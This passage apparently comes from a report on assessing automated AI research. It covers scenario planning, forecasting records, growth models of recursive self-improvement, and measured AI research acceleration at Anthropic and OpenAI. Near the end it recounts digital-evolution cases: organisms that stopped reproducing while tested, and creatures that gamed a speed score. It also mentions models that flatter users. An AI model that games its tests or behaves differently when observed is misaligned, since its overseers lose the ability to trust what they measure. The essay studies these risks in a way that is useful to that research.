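An assessment still has to lead to a decision. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, recommend using forecasts as defence planners use scenarios. Planners don't wait to agree on how likely a war over Taiwan is before they prepare for one. They ask which situations are plausible, serious and hard to handle, and they look for preparations that would help in many of them. Such an exercise might go like this:

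1. State the decision. Suppose a government must decide how closely to watch companies that automate AI research.
2. Find the disagreements that affect it. Sarma and colleagues identify three: whether present methods can reach human-level AI, how quickly AI improves after that, and how quickly the economy absorbs it.
3. Combine the possible answers into a few futures. In a "fast" future, AI research speeds itself up within a few years. In a "steady" one, progress continues but depends on new ideas from people. In a "contained" one, AI advances quickly in laboratories but changes the economy slowly.
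4. List the choices, including some that the government could expand or abandon later. Here it could wait for clear evidence of harm, pay for a permanent team of testers, or require a licence for every large training run.
5. Estimate the total cost of each choice in each future, counting both the expense and the harm it fails to prevent.

The figures below are invented to show the method.

| Choice | Fast | Steady | Contained | Worst regret |
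|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| Team of testers | 40 | 12 | 3 | 10 |
| Licence every run | 30 | 25 | 20 | 20 |

"Regret" is the difference between a choice's cost in a given future and the cost of the best choice in that future. If the fast future arrives, a government that waited pays 100 when it could have paid 30, so its regret is 70. The team of testers is not the best choice in any of the three futures, but its regret is never more than 10.

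The exercise also shows how closely people need to agree on the probabilities to choose the same option. With these costs, the team has the lowest expected cost for anyone who gives the fast future a probability between 5% and 56%, however they divide the rest between the other two futures. Two officials who put that probability at 10% and 50% could therefore vote for the same budget.

They would still need to agree on the costs. If the testers could do little in the fast future, raising their cost there from 40 to 90, licences would have the smallest worst regret. A good exercise therefore includes a search for conditions in which the favoured choice fails. The exercise also has no column for a future that nobody has imagined, which is one reason Sarma and colleagues put so much weight on flexibility and adaptiveness. A government can assign competent testers to an unexpected problem, while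 a rule written for one known hazard may be useless against another.

The last step is to name in advance the observations that would reopen the decision, and to define them precisely enough that people can agree on whether they have occurred. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, and the "substantial" automation of more than half of AI research. It is hard to tell whether the second has already happened. By Anthropic's own grading, it had happened there by August 2026 if AL3 work, in which AI collaborates, counts as substantially automated, but not if only AL4 work counts.

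### Scarce attention and lost time

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, criticized much of this work in a 2007 article on the ethics of nanotechnology. He described a pattern of argument he called "if and then". A writer says that a technology might become possible, such as an implant that enhances the brain, then explains what would follow and why it needs attention now. The "if" drops out, and readers end up debating an imagined device as though it were about to go on sale. Nordmann considered ethical attention a scarce resource and thought people should not devote it to incredible futures while real technologies raise questions today.

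The logical part of the charge is sound, and anyone can check an argument for this flaw by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. If a forecast depends on four steps, each with a 70% chance given the ones before, the chance that all four happen is about 24%. Automated AI research is no longer hypothetical, but many of the effects people attribute to it still depend on such a chain.

In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether speculation uses up attention, in a study of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading that AI might destroy humanity made people more worried about that, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about public opinion, but weaker evidence about specialists, whom Nordmann was mostly writing about, because their working hours are fixed in a way that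 worry isn't.

Rebecca Roache, a philosopher then at Oxford, replied to Nordmann in 2008 that likelihood alone should not determine which outcomes get attention. An improbable outcome may deserve some study if it would be very bad and early work could help prevent it. That seems right, and it means assessors should favour speculation that could change a decision someone faces now. A study of whether to store old models' weights clearly meets this standard, but a study of the legal rights of minds a million times faster than ours can probably wait.

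The other common charge is that assessment only causes delay. In the early 1970s, opponents jokingly called technology assessment "technology arrestment". The balloon test supports their charge, since a hose full of water would have hurt nobody and the engineers never got their measurements. Delay also harms people who are easily overlooked, such as patients who would have benefited from a drug that arrived late. A company may add that its rivals won't stop to assess anything.

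Defenders of assessment reply that the Office of Technology Assessment had no power to stop a project, and that much of the work can go on alongside development. A rough formula helps to separate useful delay from waste:

value of an assessment = chance that it changes the decision × loss avoided if it does − cost of the delay

Suppose the cheaper recipe saves $1 million a month, and a month's assessment has a 10% chance of finding a flaw that would cost $20 million to repair after release. The assessment costs $1 million in delayed savings and is worth $2 million in expected repairs avoided. But if the manager intends to use the recipe whatever the assessors find, the assessment cannot change the decision, and the critics are right that the month is wasted.

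### How technology forecasts have fared

People who write scenarios still have to judge what is plausible, even though scenarios are not predictions. Several studies have checked how good such judgements were in the past. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviews a list of 100 likely innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) examines a broader collection. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) checks forecasts about population and the economy as well as technology, all made at least ten years ahead. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scores forecasts about the weapons of 2020 that five writers, one of them a novelist, made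 in the 1990s.

| Study | Forecasts checked | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | It happened by 2000, in the reviewers' judgement | Under 50%; about 80% for computers and communication |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | It happened close to the predicted date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead; 14% beyond that |
| Mullins | 435 | It happened close to the predicted date | 35% |
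| Kott and Perconti | 81 | A working system existed anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

Much of the spread comes from differences in how forecasts were scored. Mullins allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's length, so a twenty-year forecast failed if the event came seven years early. Kott and Perconti would have given the same forecast full marks. Vague wording also made forecasts hard to score. A 1964 report forecast that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, but the bazooka, which fits that description, had entered service in 1942.

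Within each study, where all forecasts were marked the same way, some kinds did better than others. In Mullins's collection, forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 48% of the time and those based on expert opinion only 16%, but nearly all the expert forecasts came from that one 1964 report, so this is weak evidence against experts in general. By subject, forecasts about population did best, at 41%, and those about the economy did worst, at 18%. Forecasts about technologies that gather or process information were more accurate than those about physical technologies. Kott and Perconti scored them at 87% and 65%, and Albright found the same pattern. Albright suggested that the steady fall in the cost of computing was already visible in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to extend.

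Frequently revising forecasts also seems to help. The ECRI Institute (2015), which advises hospitals on new equipment, reviewed its own early forecasts and judged that 75% of them were still sound when the technologies reached routine care. It concluded, in its paper's subtitle, that "Frequent Revisions Improve Accuracy".

These figures give the share of predicted developments that occurred. They leave out developments that nobody predicted, so they do not measure unawareness. Even if every forecast came true, the list could omit the only development that mattered. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most profound limitation of their study, since an army can be ruined by one weapon that its planners never thought of.

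### Forecasts about AI

Several forecasts about AI can now be checked. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people were asked 172 questions about threats to humanity. Some were specialists in the subject, and others were "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the first 38 questions with known answers.

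Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. Across that question and three written tests of AI, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and specialists gave 24.6%. Both groups overestimated climate technology. They expected machines to remove at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

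Across all 38 questions, the typical forecaster did no better than a forecast of no change or one that extended the current trend. Combining everyone's forecasts improved accuracy, but not enough to beat extending the trend. Forecasters' accuracy was also unrelated to their views about catastrophe by 2100, so a government can't use the results to decide whose warnings to believe.

The institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, has a similar record so far. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026, and Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis two months later. The experts had considered such an event, but few can have expected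 it within about a year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that in an earlier survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for an achievement of this kind was about 2054.

Forecasts of the length of task AI can complete also look too low. The research organisation METR measures the longest software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they take a human expert. In April and May 2026 the panel's experts expected the best result to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

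Forecasters did much better on AI's effects outside the laboratory. Most expected little change in economic output or employment by now, and Todd, a writer on AI, finds that they were right. They expected AI to assist with about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Todd chose which forecasts to examine, and he had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, but the tournament showed the same pattern. The pattern also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is slow, though we cannot tell from it how long the delay will last.

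This seems to conflict with the older finding that computing is easy to forecast, but extending a trend works well only when forecasters know which trend will continue. Todd's explanation is that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster trend would last. Todd's own forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, and turned out too low.

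Another weakness is that these questions were about dates and quantities, so none of them would have revealed that a successor might flatter its users. An ordinary forecast also doesn't show officials what difference their own actions would make. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under a different investment policy.

AI systems may soon make forecasting cheaper. In a tournament that Wilson (2026) describes in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by a margin so small that chance could easily explain it. Conditional questions, the kind assessors most need answered, remain harder for AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at them about a year ago, and that specialists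 still rate AI below the best people.

### A moving target

An assessment takes time, and its subject changes in the meantime. Suppose the length of task that AI can do doubles every four months, roughly the recent rate in METR's measurements. After *t* months it has grown by a factor of

2^(*t*/4)

For a six-month assessment, this factor is 2^1.5, or about 2.8. If the assessors begin with a model that can do three-hour tasks, the best model can do tasks of eight and a half hours by the time they publish their findings. The table compares this rate with the slower rate of a doubling every seven months that Sarma and colleagues cite for the years since 2019.

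| Length of assessment | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 years | 64 times | 11 times |

At either rate, a study that took as long as those of the old Office of Technology Assessment would describe a system long out of date. Outsiders face a further delay if they cannot examine a model until its release. If the company has used the model internally for three months by then, a six-month assessment that starts at release ends nine months after internal use began, when the factor is 4.8.

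Longer tasks don't necessarily lead to more effects, or worse ones. Some findings also still apply after the model that assessors studied has been replaced. A finding that a model flatters its users in 4% of conversations applies only to that model, but a warning about automatic graders should also apply to successors trained in the same way. Assessors who are short of time can produce more lasting findings by studying kinds of effect and the training methods that produce them.

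Assessors can also consider systems that don't exist yet. An assessment that takes six months and should stay useful for another year has to cover systems that can handle tasks 23 times as long as present systems can, which in this example means tasks of 68 hours. Nobody can test such a system before it exists, so this part must rely on scenarios, and Nordmann's warning applies to it in full. Sarma and colleagues instead favour frequent monitoring, with several indicators that analysts update as evidence arrives, because annual assessments may be too slow. They also sped up their own report by having language models write most of the first draft while people directed and checked the work.

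These calculations assume that the doubling time stays the same. If automated research made each doubling take 10% less time than the last, the factor for a six-month assessment would rise only from 2.8 to 2.9, but the factor over two years would rise from 64 to more than 400.

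## Whether automated research speeds itself up

The time AI capability takes to double will keep shrinking only if AI systems add research effort faster than improvements become harder to find. Economists have long used growth equations to describe this contest in ordinary research, and in 2026 Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek applied a model of this family to AI. In a simple form:

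growth rate of capability = *k* × *E*ᵃ / *A*ᵇ

Here *A* is capability, *E* is research effort and *k* is a constant. The exponent *a* shows how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent *b* shows how much harder progress becomes as capability rises.

While people do the research, *E* depends on hiring. Suppose instead that AI systems do all of it, and that doubling their capability doubles the effort they supply. Then *E* is proportional to *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to

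*A*^(*a* − *b*)

If *a* is larger than *b*, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If they are equal, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. If *a* is smaller, growth slows. The table shows how much a small difference between *a* and *b* matters when the first doubling takes a year.

| *a* − *b* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
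| 0.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 years |
| 0 | The same | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 15% longer | 20 years |

Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold increase, so even the fading process produces a large increase. In the top row, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. No real process does that, so some limit missing from the equation must end the acceleration first.

The ratio *a*/*b* is the number of doublings of capability that one doubling of effort eventually produces. It was about five for the computer chips in Thorstad's example. A high ratio leads to an explosion only if the technology does its own research, and AI systems do not yet do all of their own research.

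### Computing power as a second input

AI researchers also need computing power to run experiments. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, has suggested a rough formula for combining the two inputs, which Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses in a note on how much AI speeds up research:

*E* = *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

*L* is research labour by people or AI, and *C* is computing power. If *C* stays fixed while *L* grows with capability, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(0.55*a* − *b*). Research then accelerates only if *a* is more than about 1.8 times *b*.

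This formula assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. If labour can only partly replace chips, a fixed number of chips limits research effort. In one standard version with equal weights, even infinitely fast researchers would only double it. Progress would then slow, because each improvement would still be harder than the last.

In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which description is right, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic calculation suggested that labour could readily replace computing power. When they allowed for the growing size of the leading models, which makes a realistic experiment more expensive, the calculation suggested the opposite. Data from only four companies make it hard to choose between these results.

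OpenAI's experience in August 2026 suggests that chips are scarce. After the company restricted work on one class of models, that class's computing power fell by 59% in a week in the experiments OpenAI analysed. Researchers' increased use of other models offset about 85% of the drop, OpenAI reports. Companies also keep buying more chips. Kwa puts the growth at threefold a year, which by Greenblatt's formula multiplies research effort by about 1.6 every year even if AI adds nothing to labour. Progress could therefore accelerate even if the self-improving loop were too weak to sustain the acceleration by itself.

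### Amdahl's law

AI does not speed up every part of research equally. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the parts of a job that stay slow limit the speed of the whole. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest does not change,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Speeding up 90% of the work fiftyfold makes the whole process about 8.5 times faster, because 1 / (0.1 + 0.018) ≈ 8.5. The other 10% of the work then takes 85% of the total time.

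| Share of the work made 50 times as fast | Speed of the whole |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times |
| 75% | 3.8 times |
| 90% | 8.5 times |
| 99% | 34 times |
| 100% | 50 times |

People on both sides of the argument can use this table. Research cannot accelerate without limit while some tasks stay slow. But raising the automated share from 90% to 100% multiplies overall speed by almost six, a bigger gain than going from 50% to 90%. If the last tasks were automated quickly, a company whose progress had looked manageable for years could speed up sharply within months.

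The law assumes that a job needs its parts in fixed proportions, but researchers can change the proportions. Someone who can get code with almost no effort may test ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test. Kwa points out that if coding used to take half of researchers' time, and each unit of research always needed the same amount of code, instant coding could at most double the code they produce. Code output at Anthropic has risen much more than that.

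### Anthropic's figures

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before the company released its coding agent in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

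Staff estimates are lower but also unreliable. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its newest model, Mythos Preview, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In a randomised trial by METR in 2025, experienced software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing, and for counting a missing answer as a negative one.

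The 2025 trial used much weaker models. Newer trials may underestimate how much AI helps, because they require some people to work without it, and those who benefit most are the least willing to do so. In February METR reported that its follow-up study was missing the most active users of AI and many of the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most. It concluded that its estimate was probably too low.

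Anthropic also asks every new model to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The task never changes, so it compares models fairly, but the starting code left a lot of room for improvement. Real training runs, which engineers have already optimised, will not become 52 times as fast.

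The weak-supervisor experiment, in which Claude agents did far better than two human researchers on small models, also had a fixed goal. Choosing what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions at which a researcher had gone off course, showed its models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the AI or the person had the better idea. The judge preferred the best model's idea 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But these were all moments when the researcher had done badly. In 127 others, where the researcher's next step was already good, the judge preferred the AI's only about 20% of the time.

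Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of research work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to the article, Anthropic built the measure from Slack messages and other work records. The share doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If AI did that 26% instantly and did nothing for the rest, Amdahl's law would make research only 1.35 times as fast overall. The actual effect could be larger, since AI also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, if people have to spend more time checking AI's work.

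### From lines of code to the pace of progress

Kwa used the eightfold rise in code to estimate how much more research each person does. If half of a researcher's time once went on coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives

√8 ≈ 2.8

The result stays close to 2.8 under quite different assumptions about how well code can replace other work, but it is more sensitive to the quality of the code. If AI helps most with unimportant code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI-written code is also nearly twice as long as it needs to be, as the 2025 trial tentatively suggests, the estimate falls to about 2. Kwa's personal estimate is roughly 2.5, and some colleagues at METR disagree.

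AI agents add labour but no chips, so by Greenblatt's formula, 2.8 times the labour makes research about 1.8 times as fast (2.8^0.55). Doubling the pace would take about 3.5 times the labour.

If researchers had produced four times as much in March, as the staff poll suggested, the same formula implies that Anthropic's overall pace should have been about 2.1 times what it would have been without AI. But in April the company said that AI's contribution was "well short" of a sustained doubling. Either the staff overestimated their own gains, or extra labour does less for the overall pace than Greenblatt's formula assumes. In August Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but the company did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

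### OpenAI's figures

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time, so this comes to about 25 hours per human workday, or roughly one agent per person running round the clock. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as more than three days of research output, but the figure measures running time, and hours spent on failed experiments count as much as hours that produce findings.

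In August, the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew greatly over that time, so agents do not account for all of the increase. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

In a November update, OpenAI reported that between March and October its agents' success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, also rose from about $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October.

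OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. By Greenblatt's formula, losing that much computing power would slow a team to 85% of its former pace, and losing that many staff would slow it to about 76%. If losing the agents would slow a team by as much, the agents make it only 17% to 32% faster. The researchers were guessing, and some may have assumed they could fall back on older agents. Still, their answers suggest a much smaller speedup than the staff poll at Anthropic, even though both groups use agents all day.

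### The length of tasks

METR's task-length measurements are closer to research output than hours worked or lines written, which are inputs. The usual figure is the length of task that a model completes half the time, a lower bar than the 80% in the expert panel's forecasts. That length once doubled about every seven months and now doubles about every four. The forum essay *METR Time Horizons* puts the newer doubling time at about three and a half months, roughly a tenfold increase a year. It warns that the measurements cover only coding tasks, on which AI companies focus disproportionately.

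A shorter doubling time is not in itself evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. The faster trend began in 2024, when Claude still wrote almost none of Anthropic's code, so something else must have started it. A self-accelerating process would keep shortening its doubling time, and the data do not clearly show that. Anthropic gives examples from three of its own models, which could do tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. That is four and a half doublings in the first year and three in the second. Three models are too few to establish a slowdown, but they are no evidence of acceleration either. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* places the 12-hour model, Claude Opus 4.6, slightly above the trend at 50% reliability and on or just below it at 80%.

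The measure may also fail to show any future acceleration in progress. METR estimated that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR could test without writing new tasks.

### An outside estimate

In an October 2026 RAND paper on recursive self-improvement, Sarma and colleagues concluded that it was unclear how much AI was speeding up AI research. Companies did not systematically report how much of the work AI did, how much computing power went to AI-directed experiments, or how many improvements came from AI's ideas.

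Three weeks later METR published an answer for one company, based on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The earlier period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR plotted the test scores of Anthropic's models over time, including three internal models better than any the public has used, and the line became about twice as steep around October 2025.

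Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR then looked for the cause of the speed-up and ruled out extra computing power. A burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but METR did not think these could explain why it had lasted so long. Its best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning for this estimate from the public version, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

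This is the best evidence so far that automating AI research affects the pace of progress and not only the amount of code. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra pace, then AI alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, which happens to match the figure from lines of code. The timing fits less well. By Kwa's figures, Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and eight times in the one after. Under the same two formulas, those figures imply overall speed-ups of 1.3, 1.6 and 1.8, which is a steady climb rather than a sudden bend in October. METR's range is wide enough to allow for either.

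Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, treats the report as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, and stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. Anthropic redacted that analysis too. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) argues that a doubling of overall progress understates what AI is doing, because AI must far more than double the speed of research labour to achieve it. That is correct if the doubling comes from AI, and Greenblatt's formula puts the required increase in research labour at a factor of 3.5. But the same arithmetic implies that, to double the pace again with the same chips, AI would have to multiply research labour by another 3.5.

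### Four models of what comes next

The experts who met in July 2025 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, often talked past one another because they had different pictures of how automation works. In their account of the workshop, Toner and colleagues describe four:

- **Explosion.** AI automates a growing share of research, and the gain in productivity goes from perhaps 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold and a thousandfold. Faster progress soon removes any bottleneck, and people's involvement falls towards zero.
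- **Fizzle.** AI again automates more and more of the work, but each improvement needs so much more research than the last that capability levels off fairly early.
- **Amdahl's law.** AI takes over some activities, such as writing code and running experiments, but not others, such as devising a whole research programme. The slow activities set the pace, and people stay closely involved.
- **Expanding pie.** As AI takes over some tasks, researchers find that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Progress may be very fast, but people remain central.

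In the growth equation, the explosion occurs when *a* is above *b* and the fizzle when *a* is below *b*, once the calculation allows for computing power. The other two models do not assume that AI supplies all the research effort. In one, the list of tasks is fixed, so each task that AI learns brings full automation closer. In the other, new tasks keep appearing, so AI could learn every task on today's list and still not do half of next year's work.

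The workshop concluded that evidence might not settle the dispute in advance, because people who expect fast progress and people who expect slow progress can both explain away what they see. At the time, the leading models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress blamed the software around the model, which they thought engineers would soon fix. When AI automates more tasks, those who expect fast progress see the start of a feedback loop. The others reply that AI is learning the tasks that are easiest to specify and score, so quick progress on them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner.

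METR's failure to find a bottleneck at Anthropic is ambiguous in the same way. As Toner and colleagues point out, a limit that nobody has observed may not exist, or may not have begun to matter. Human review of code was not an obvious limit on Anthropic's work until Claude wrote so much of the code.

Even if AI research accelerates rapidly, its effects on the rest of the world could come more slowly. Some people at the workshop thought an AI system able to automate AI research would obviously be good at most other things. Others expected it to need a lot of new data for each field and long series of real-world experiments, each depending on the result of the last. Such a delay would give governments some time to respond, but only if they knew the research had sped up.

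### What researchers expect, and why

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI gets very good at coding, then does parts of the research under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles by itself. Most researchers at the leading companies thought steady improvement would be enough to follow this path, while academics more often expected to need a conceptual breakthrough. Only two of the 25 clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

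Interviewees mentioned computing power most often as a limit, in 11 interviews, and data in five. Fifteen people distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought AI could already produce plenty of ideas but had difficulty telling the good ones from the bad. One doctoral student added that most ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while a model tends to learn what is typical.

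The two groups gave different reasons for their disagreement. People at the companies said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another, but acknowledged that believers are more likely to join such companies. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises in AI and to companies' need to impress investors. One doctoral student said that academics who raise the subject risk looking like cranks. Social pressure on both sides makes agreement within either group weaker evidence than it seems.

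The sample was not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts and recommendations. Claude sorted the participants' positions into the categories the paper counts. The interviews are therefore a better guide to people's reasons than to how many researchers hold each view.

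Most of the participants named something that would change their minds, and AI systems have nearly met one of these conditions. Several participants wanted to see AI handle tasks of about 40 hours, at a time when the best systems managed one or two. One participant thought this would take another five doublings in task length. By the following spring, Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, an increase of three or four doublings.

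### Measurements that would separate the models

The figures that companies publish most readily, such as the share of code that AI writes, rise under all four models. To tell the models apart, people would need to know how the pace of progress changes as that share rises, and what work is left for researchers.

| Model | Yearly efficiency gains with a fixed research budget of computing power | Where researchers' time goes |
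|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Keep growing | Less and less is needed anywhere |
| Fizzle | Shrink, even as AI does more of the work | Less and less is needed anywhere |
| Amdahl's law | Grow, then stop growing | The same few slow tasks |
| Expanding pie | Depend on how fast people do the new tasks | Tasks that were not on last year's list |

Companies can measure efficiency by the computing power they need to train a model to a given loss. If a new training method reaches the old loss with a third of the computing power, the gain is threefold. Some companies already track this, according to Toner and colleagues. To show whether automated research speeds itself up, they would also need to report how much computing power the research used, because otherwise nobody can tell whether better agents or extra chips produced the gain. OpenAI's count of experiments per researcher has the same problem.

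The right-hand column requires a record of how researchers spend their time, using a list of tasks that can grow. Epoch AI's list would do as a start, provided that someone regularly adds new kinds of work. Toner and colleagues also suggest recording how often an AI system would deserve to be first author of an improvement, and how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed. Chan and colleagues propose tracking the capital share of research spending, which rises when companies spend more on machines relative to staff. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three measures that the company has begun to publish, none of which measures research output: AI's share of research, the oversight of agents, and the allocation of computing power.

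A controlled experiment would give better evidence about cause. METR had trouble running its trials because people did not want to work without AI. A company could avoid this by giving some teams its newest agents and others the agents from six months earlier. The teams would have similar projects and the same number of chips, and the company would compare how much each team improved training efficiency. Repeating the experiment with every generation would show whether better agents still produce proportionately more progress. It would be expensive, and the teams with older agents would fall behind competitors during the experiment.

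Even good measurements would take time to distinguish an explosion from ordinary exponential growth. Suppose *a* exceeds *b* by 0.2 and the first doubling takes 12 months. The second takes about ten and a half months and the third about nine, so growth is only about 1.3 times as fast in the third doubling as in the first. With 11 weeks of inside access, METR could only narrow its estimate of Anthropic's speed-up to between 1.3 and 3. By the time the difference was clear, capability would have grown at least eightfold.

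## Whether AI-designed systems have effects nobody foresaw

A model eight times as capable as its ancestor may also have changed in ways that no capability test measures. Researchers have little direct evidence about such changes, because no developer has disclosed a system that designed its own successor. But they have decades of experience with automated search, and some with agents that rewrite their own code. They have also run many experiments on how data from one model affects the next.

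### Circuits and creatures

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, had a computer breed an electronic circuit that could tell a high tone from a low one. He used a chip that software can rewire. The computer loaded 50 random layouts in turn onto a grid of 100 cells in one corner of the chip, tested each on the two tones, and bred new layouts from the best. Thompson gave the circuit no clock, the regular pulse that keeps the parts of a digital circuit in step. After a few thousand generations, the circuit could tell the tones apart almost perfectly.

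Thompson then disabled cells to see which ones the circuit needed. Some of the necessary cells had no wired path to the output. They presumably affected their neighbours through the power supply or stray electromagnetic fields, but he could not establish how. The circuit also worked less well when he moved it to another part of the chip.

He had left out the clock on purpose, hoping that evolution would exploit physical behaviour that engineers normally suppress. So he foresaw the kind of result he got, but not that apparently disconnected cells would matter. The circuit stayed within the grid he assigned to it, but a limit only on cells and wires does not cover effects that travel by other routes, just as proofs about processors did not cover Spectre.

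Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many colleagues collected similar stories in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In one, simulated creatures bred for speed grew into tall towers that moved fast by falling over. In another, a researcher tested simulated organisms separately and removed any that reproduced too quickly, and the population evolved to stop reproducing during the test. Lehman and his colleagues had asked researchers for surprises and chose from 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how common surprises are. But it shows that automated search often finds a way to score well without doing what the researcher wanted. By 2018, anyone who automated a design could have known that this kind of effect was possible.

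### A perfect score

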